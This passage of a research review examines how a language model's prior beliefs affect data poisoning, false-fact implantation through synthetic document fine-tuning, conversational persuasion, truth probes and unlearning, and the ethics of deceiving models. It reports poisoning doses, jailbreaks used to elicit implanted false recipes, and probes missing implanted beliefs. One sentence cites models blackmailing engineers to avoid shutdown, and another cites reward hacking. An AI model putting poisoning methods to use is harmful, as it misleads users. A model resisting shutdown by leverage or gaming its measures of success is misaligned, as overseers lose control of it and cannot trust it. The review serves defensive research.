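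The true capital's average lead in log-probability per token fell from 18.4 to 0.15 for the facts that held, and from 16.4 to −0.30 for the facts that flipped. Both groups moved about equally far, but the facts that flipped had started with a slightly smaller lead. The formula from Kaplan and colleagues predicts the same pattern for facts lost by accident. However, the difference between the groups is small, and 33 cases are too few to give it much weight.

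### How much false text is enough

The number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

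A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, in this case useless output. Implanting a false fact may well take more text, because it has to displace a true one, whereas the model has no earlier belief about what the trigger should do. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents for each false fact.

The best-known medical experiment, reported in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), falls at the lower end of that range. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as saying that they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and that harmful content rose by 4.8 per cent. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. But the experiment measured harmful answers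 in general, so it doesn't show how many articles it takes to reverse one particular medical belief.

Attackers can also introduce false facts through user feedback, which many developers use as training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested this with false but plausible headlines about widely known subjects. A small model agreed with the false versions 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% afterwards, and 100 examples were enough for a significant effect. The 34% starting rate suggests that the model already accepted some of the headlines because they were plausible.

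Developers cannot rely on filtering to keep such material out. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted on public web pages could survive filtering in 0.13% of documents from Common Crawl, the web archive behind most open training sets. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of one such set. Filters for harmful content also tend to miss false facts.

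Labelling a false document as false may not protect a model that trains on it. Mayne and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents marked as false and found that the models still showed belief in the claims 88.6% of the time on average. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports the same effect, known as negation neglect, for documents annotated as fictional. One likely reason is that training rewards the model for predicting every sentence, including the false ones, while the label adds only a few tokens. If so, training on an article that debunks a rumour at length might make a model more likely to believe the rumour.

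### Are obscure facts the soft targets?

The strongest evidence that obscure facts can be overwritten with less poisoned data comes from *Swallowing the Poison Pills* (Peng, Wu and Chen, 2025). The researchers matched ten popular subjects with obscure ones from the same field, using web searches and Wikipedia page views to judge popularity. For example, they paired the chip maker Nvidia with Lattice Semiconductor. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on texts with one wrong detail, such as the year a company was founded.

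After training on 200 false texts, the model's error rate for the falsified detail had risen by 34.9 percentage points for popular subjects and 53.6 points for obscure ones. The gap remained when the false texts made up only 1% or 2% of the training data. The model's scores on standard benchmarks fell by about a point at most.

Peng and colleagues suggest that a model stores popular facts redundantly and links them to many others. Smaller and compressed models, which should have less redundancy, were more vulnerable. This supports the idea that evidence weight protects a belief during fine-tuning, although the researchers measured a subject's popularity, not the model's prior belief about it. Their error rate also counts any wrong answer, so an obscure fact might be easier to damage without being easier to replace with the particular falsehood an attacker wants.

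Churina and colleagues report the opposite, that general facts flipped more readily than specialised ones, but their evidence is weaker. Their examples of resistant, specialised knowledge include the word for a doctor who performs operations, which most people know. They name "What animal runs the fastest?" as one of the most easily flipped questions, but their table ranks it among the most reliable. They also gave each fact a different false alternative, so a fact could have flipped easily because its alternative was plausible.

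Recent facts are a separate case. False versions of events after the model's knowledge cutoff were easy to implant, partly because the model already leaned towards them. An attacker may also have fewer accurate reports to compete with while a story is new. That advantage could fade as more are published and the developer trains on them.

The evidence that weakly held facts are easy to tamper with comes mostly from the mathematics of training updates and from facts lost by accident. But in the edits by Ge and colleagues, only the probability of the new answer predicted success. A defender should therefore worry more about whether the model already assigns a high probability to a specific falsehood than about whether it is uncertain of the truth.

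How easily people notice a false belief may matter as much as how easily it can be implanted. Many users would notice if a model named Berlin as the capital of France, but few would notice a wrong founding date for Lattice Semiconductor. Some medical facts are similarly obscure, and errors in them could do much more harm. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that specific medication names are among the rarest medical terms in a large training corpus, while terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common. If rarer facts take less poisoned data to corrupt, facts about individual drugs are both easier to corrupt and harder for patients to check.

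One thousand short statements were enough to overturn a model's beliefs about facts as familiar as national capitals. The obscurity of a fact and the plausibility of the false claim probably affect how hard an attack is, but no known level of prior belief makes an attack impossible.

### What a before-and-after check can miss

Before each round of training, a developer can use the model's prior beliefs to list which facts to monitor. The obvious candidates are facts where an error would cause harm and the model already gives some false version a fair probability. However, someone has to guess the false version in advance. Measuring entropy doesn't require that guess, but entropy can stay the same when one confident answer replaces another.

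The list also has to cover the meaning of a claim, not only its details. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts saying that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The trained models claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight false answers.

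The next step is to ask the same questions before and after training. The form of the question matters. In one example from Churina and colleagues, the model answered a direct question correctly until all of the training text was false, but when asked to complete a sentence, it gave a different answer with only 10% of the text false. Their scoring was loose, though, since the completed sentence referred to "a small, hard disc made of vulcanized rubber", which fairly describes a hockey puck, the correct answer.

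The capitals experiment shows that comparing log-odds gives earlier warning than comparing answers. A fact whose lead has shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 still passes a test of which answer the model prefers. To test whether such weakened facts affect decisions, Tian and Rizoiu used the models in a guessing game. A model answered whether a country's capital was in various groups of four cities, and a fixed rule used only those answers to pick the capital from eight cities. In the smallest model, 26 of the 63 correct picks that training changed to the false capital involved facts that still passed the direct test.

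The direct test can also exaggerate the damage. After training on 1,000 false statements per fact, the eight models almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly. But in the game, the false capital was picked only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on matching true statements.

Ordinary training also changes a model, so this comparison needs a control trained on accurate text. One model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.39 points after training on false capitals, but it fell only 0.31 points less after training on true ones. Churina and colleagues attribute a large drop in common-sense reasoning to poisoning. The average drop in their 3-billion-parameter model was 0.12 to 0.16, but an equally long run on clean text produced a drop of 0.15 to 0.17. A drop in benchmark scores is therefore poor evidence of tampering, and there is no reason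 to consider a model safe because its scores hold steady.

Updates are meant to change some beliefs, so monitoring for changes also produces false alarms. If a developer monitors 100,000 facts and a routine update legitimately changes 1% of them, someone has to check all the changes against outside sources to separate those 1,000 from the few that an attacker caused. Automated checks can help in some fields. The medical researchers screened answers against a database of known biomedical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, though roughly a fifth of the flags were wrong.

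Truth probes avoid the problem of question wording, but they detect what the model itself represents as false. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for catching deceptive models, limits its target to statements the model believes to be false, so it excludes fully implanted facts. Sutradhar and Roger found that a model trained on a false fact showed no more internal signs of falsity when reading it than models show when recalling true facts. A probe of the resulting model can therefore reveal less when an attack succeeds more completely.

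Running the probe on the earlier model avoids this, and a developer could use that model to screen new training text for claims the probe classifies as false. But this screening would also flag true news that contradicts what the model learned before, and miss falsehoods about subjects the model hadn't learned about.

A corrupted fact can be hard to repair fully, even after it is found. When Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models further on data without the false statements, the number of answers naming the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct capitals restored the direct answers, with the true capital ahead in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But where the false statements had replaced the true ones, accuracy in the guessing game was only 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from chance. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same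 correction. This result comes from three runs of a single model, and the damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, but it is still a reason to keep a clean checkpoint.

### Persuasion in conversation

An attacker can also argue with a model instead of changing its training data. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the original belief returns in the next conversation unless the developer later trains on the exchange.

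Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. Each model received up to four persuasive messages in favour of the wrong answer, and after every message they checked its answer with a separate prompt. GPT-4o-mini resisted in 71.7% of cases and the smallest Llama model in 3.5%. Size did not explain the differences, since a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters resisted more often than one with 72 billion. Models resisted least on medical questions, in 18.0% of cases on average, compared with 43.5% for general knowledge.

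Asking a model to state its confidence lowered its resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, although the researchers had expected it to raise resistance, as it can in people. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by an average of 18.7 points, while two of the smaller models mostly became more resistant. Stated confidence was more useful as a warning sign, because answers that later flipped tended to start with lower confidence, which then declined from one message to the next. This fits the guess that weakly held beliefs are easier to overwrite, but these answers changed during a conversation, without fine-tuning.

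Defences also worked better on some models than on others. Telling GPT-4o-mini to keep its correct answers despite persuasive arguments raised its resistance from 60.1% to 95.0% on a set of difficult cases, and fine-tuning it on its own failures raised it to 98.6%. The same kind of fine-tuning left both Llama models below 14%. Huang and colleagues used only arguments for wrong answers, so a model that ignores every argument, including correct ones, could also score highly.

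## What does prior belief mean for developers who implant beliefs on purpose?

Developers who implant beliefs face the same constraint as attackers, since a false claim is more likely to be implanted successfully if it is already plausible to the model. But developers often need more than a changed answer. A false belief meant to prevent harm has to survive attempts to elicit the truth, and the model's other knowledge has to stay intact.

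The most ambitious use of implanted beliefs is to replace dangerous knowledge. A model that has learned false instructions for making a poison would give the false version even to someone who bypassed its safeguards. Researchers also build "model organisms", models with a known flaw or false belief, to study how it affects behaviour or check whether auditors can find it. Some safety tests rely on giving a model false beliefs about its situation.

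Developers can also teach a model about the values they intend it to have, in the hope that it will act on them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case in which models from several companies blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) found that training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, or game the measure of success, could make the behaviour more or less common, even though the documents contained no examples of it. A model probably has little earlier evidence about its own character, so claims about its character may be as easy to implant as news from after its knowledge cutoff.

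### False recipes

Wang and colleagues tried to replace dangerous knowledge in Claude 3.5 Haiku by training it on false information about how to make ricin, methamphetamine and Molotov cocktails, and how to break into a laboratory of the highest biosafety level. The fine-tuned models still refused direct requests. When the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat such refusals, with 400 worked examples, the models almost always gave the false information, such as a Molotov cocktail recipe that called for orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint.

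A second jailbreak, which searches automatically for text that defeats refusals, failed on the original model but worked on the fine-tuned models, which then gave the false version every time. Fine-tuning may therefore have weakened the refusals slightly. The score on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, also fell from 0.96 to 0.9. General abilities stayed about the same, and the models trained on false ricin and methamphetamine recipes did no worse at college chemistry.

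Standard benchmarks can miss other damage, though. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things such as Hogwarts and an invented substance called orrenite were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, even though their scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed.

The jailbreak test also recorded only which version the model gave. A malicious user might get further by asking the model to criticise its own recipe, just as the model trained on cubic gravity rejected that law when shown the true one. Wang and colleagues leave open whether users could find the truth by comparing answers, or whether a model with a search tool could still help them. They did not report how firmly the model had believed the true instructions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether prior belief made any difference.

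A larger attempt to corrupt dangerous knowledge failed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models knew little about the subject and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it. The researchers expected false information to add protection, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite a collection of biology texts in two ways, one with changes that non-experts would not notice and one with radical changes and constant references to high-school cell biology. They then mixed the rewritten texts into the final phase of training.

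The false texts seemed to slow relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions, but O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. On other tests, the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores for dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the full set of questions, so some of the benchmark is easy to guess. They had removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some shortcuts may have remained.

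They also suspect that rewriting texts one at a time failed to create a coherent set of false beliefs. In the experiments by Wang's team, it mattered that all the documents about a fact described the same false world. The failure is therefore weak evidence about prior belief. The filtered models had little to overwrite, which might have made them easy to mislead, but the false texts may have contradicted one another. The tests also measured how many true answers the models gave, not whether they believed the false ones.

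### Does a model hold dangerous knowledge firmly?

Dangerous knowledge is probably easier to replace if a model has seen it less often. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) found that knowledge is harder to remove from a model that has seen it often. They trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others. They then trained the models to stop answering questions about particular people, such as where they worked.

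In the smallest model, accuracy on the questions about employers fell below 20% for both the frequent and the rare biographies. But when the model had to complete a biography from its opening, its accuracy was about 20 points higher for the frequent ones. Larger models kept even more of what they seemed to have forgotten. OLMo-7B also forgot capitals that were rare in its training data more readily than common ones. These methods suppress an answer without supplying a false one, so the results are only a rough guide to how replacing a belief would work.

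Instructions for a Molotov cocktail presumably appear in many histories and news reports, while a specialised laboratory method may appear in only a few papers. The laboratory method may be more dangerous for a model to reveal, because a malicious user can't easily find it elsewhere. That would help developers, since obscure details seem to be the easiest to corrupt.

However, specialised methods depend on general chemistry and biology, which the model knows well and developers want it to keep. If a false claim contradicts this general knowledge, the model might reject it on reflection, as with cubic gravity. A false detail that fits the model's other knowledge should last longer, but it might not be enough to make a dangerous procedure fail.

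Developers could use the model's own probabilities to choose among possible falsehoods, although those probabilities explained only part of the variation across Slocum's 24 facts. Plausible falsehoods may also be safer, because training a model to say things it believes are false can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

### Distinguishable does not mean disbelieved

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most implanted facts as true. The researchers then ran a stricter test of whether anything in the activations could separate implanted falsehoods from truths.

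The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements about 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. These probes are called adversarial because they are trained on known implanted falsehoods. They missed all the invented events from after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it, but caught most of the other false facts. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the training data, the probes caught more of the pre-cutoff events but still missed all the later ones.

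A probe can detect a false fact that the model believes, because it can use any difference between true and false statements, and they may differ in more than truth. Similarly, a person can believe two facts equally and still remember learning one at school and the other from a podcast.

Slocum's team tried to rule out the simplest differences that the probes might have detected. The implanted true facts also came from synthetic documents, so a probe that only detected synthetic text would have misclassified them. But when the team broke one probe down into simpler features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal the content seemed. The features for hypothetical scenarios could be a sign of doubt, if the model represents the false fact as a supposition, but those for normality may only reflect the documents' frequent use of words such as "surprising".

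Even a difference unrelated to doubt could matter later, because a more capable model that knew about synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) might use that difference to work out which of its beliefs are false. The model may also represent an implanted fact differently from a true one even if the probes miss the difference, since they can detect only linear differences and had just 59 subjects to learn from.

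### When a test counts pretending as belief

Behavioural tests can also fail in the opposite direction, by counting a claim as a belief when the model is only going along with it. On the main tests used by Wang and colleagues, stating the false version in the system prompt did at least as well as SDF for the more plausible facts.

A critic of these tests repeated part of the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with a false claim about honey spoiling. When a prompt told the model to pretend the claim was true, the model scored 100% on all four main tests. It still scored at or near 100% when the prompt also warned it about false training or described the true facts.

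The pretending model in Slocum's experiments failed under scrutiny that most SDF models withstood. This suggests that SDF does more than teach a model to pretend, but the wording of the prompt may affect how well the tests can tell the pretending model from SDF models.

The critic proposed testing whether a model acts on a false belief when doing so conflicts with another goal. Suppose a developer implants the claim that bleach is a good sports drink. A model that believes this claim would presumably encourage someone who plans to drink bleach, whereas one that is only pretending to believe it would warn them. But some models comply with harmful requests even when their written reasoning describes the situation as fictional, so a developer using this test could also mistake pretending for belief.

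A belief can also depend on which character the model is playing. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training a model on documents that said a certain claim is false but Qwen3 believes it. The model then acted as though the claim were true only when the system prompt called it Qwen3. A developer who tested the model only under that name would conclude that the false belief had taken hold.

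Training a model to do well on a test of belief makes the test less informative. Sutradhar and Roger used the same criterion to reward their model and to measure its belief, and they caution that its high scores may not reflect how deeply it believes the facts.

### How long does an implanted belief last?

Training on unrelated material does not seem to remove an implanted belief. When Wang and colleagues trained their models further on mathematical reasoning, belief in the false facts did not fall. Training that targets the belief could be more likely to remove it. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* reports that, after retraining, no unlearning technique came close to halving models' accuracy on held-out questions.

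The same article suggests teaching false facts as an alternative, because a model that can't tell which of its beliefs are false would have trouble recovering the truth. Wang and colleagues propose a demanding standard, in which a model still can't separate its true beliefs from the implanted ones after training to do so. The adversarial probes suggest that only the most plausible falsehoods would come close to meeting it.

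Implanted beliefs may also be easier to remove than ordinary knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared fine-tuned knowledge with knowledge from the original training in two models that process images and text. The fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply during the first pass of unlearning, while the original knowledge declined much more slowly. However, fine-tuned facts in such tests are often isolated, and the varied documents used in SDF may connect a fact more closely to the rest of the model's knowledge.

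No known study has measured whether prior belief predicts how easily further training reverses an implanted fact. The toy model of training suggests that it should. An implausible falsehood usually ends up with a lower probability than a plausible one, so the true answer needs a smaller increase in probability to overtake it.

Some of the other experiments by Slocum and colleagues are consistent with this. When they began every synthetic document with a statement that its purpose was to make language models believe something false, belief in egregious facts fell, but belief in the other facts changed little or not at all. When models reasoned at length, they switched between the true and false claims in at most 10% of cases, usually towards the truth for egregious facts and towards the falsehood for more plausible ones. Even so, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce belief in any class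 of fact.

When Wang's team described the true facts in the system prompt, the fine-tuned models went back to choosing the true answer in multiple-choice questions, but their belief in the false facts fell much less on open questions. A model that works as an agent may keep encountering the truth, and Wang and colleagues warn that it could gradually correct its false beliefs.

### Is it acceptable to deceive a model?

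Some researchers object to implanting false beliefs even if it works. Models already encounter lies on web pages and from users, but developers control fine-tuning and use it to teach a model how to behave, so critics see false training documents as a breach of trust. They also worry that the practice could make models more suspicious or distressed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that current models often express discomfort when asked about learning false information, and that it is an open question whether models have preferences that deserve moral consideration.

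Another objection is that implanting beliefs could make it harder for a model to trust developers later. A developer might want to offer a model a deal, such as a reward for admitting that it has goals of its own. If the model knows that developers can change its beliefs, it has less reason to believe the offer. It can't rely on its memory of honest treatment either, because someone could have implanted that too.

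Wang and colleagues urge caution in using SDF outside research. If a company does use it in a widely deployed model, they advise telling the model that it has undergone SDF, even without saying which facts were involved, and announcing the decision publicly. Defenders compare this to a virology professor who warns students on the first day that the course contains some false details to hinder anyone planning to build a weapon. The students would still have reason to trust the professor on other subjects.

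Critics reply that this kind of disclosure could make a model doubt everything its developers teach it. They also question whether developers can deceive research models without losing the trust of deployed ones. Researchers often want research models to be as similar as possible to deployed ones, and a deployed model may suspect it is being tested.

Telling a model about SDF does not seem to make the technique less effective. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a post about SDF before implanting the false facts. In a separate test, they put the post in the system prompt of models that already believed the false facts. Neither step reduced belief. Developers therefore have little practical reason to hide their use of SDF, but disclosing it does not help a model identify which of its beliefs are false.

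### Strengthening true beliefs

Much of the honesty objection disappears if the implanted fact is true. A developer could look for true facts that a model believes only weakly and train it on documents that support them, perhaps to protect those beliefs against later poisoning.

Synthetic documents can teach true facts. Wang and colleagues compared real documents about events after a model's knowledge cutoff with an equal number of tokens of synthetic documents about the same events. The synthetic documents taught the events about as well as the real ones, and sometimes better. But the model was learning new facts in this experiment, rather than strengthening its belief in ones it already half-knew.

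Gekhman's training on half-known facts and the early exposure that Feng and colleagues tested are closer to reinforcement, and both helped somewhat. But neither team strengthened a particular true belief and then tried to replace it with a falsehood.

Strengthening a belief in advance could still be worthwhile, because retraining a poisoned model on the truth may not fully repair it, as the experiment with false capitals showed.
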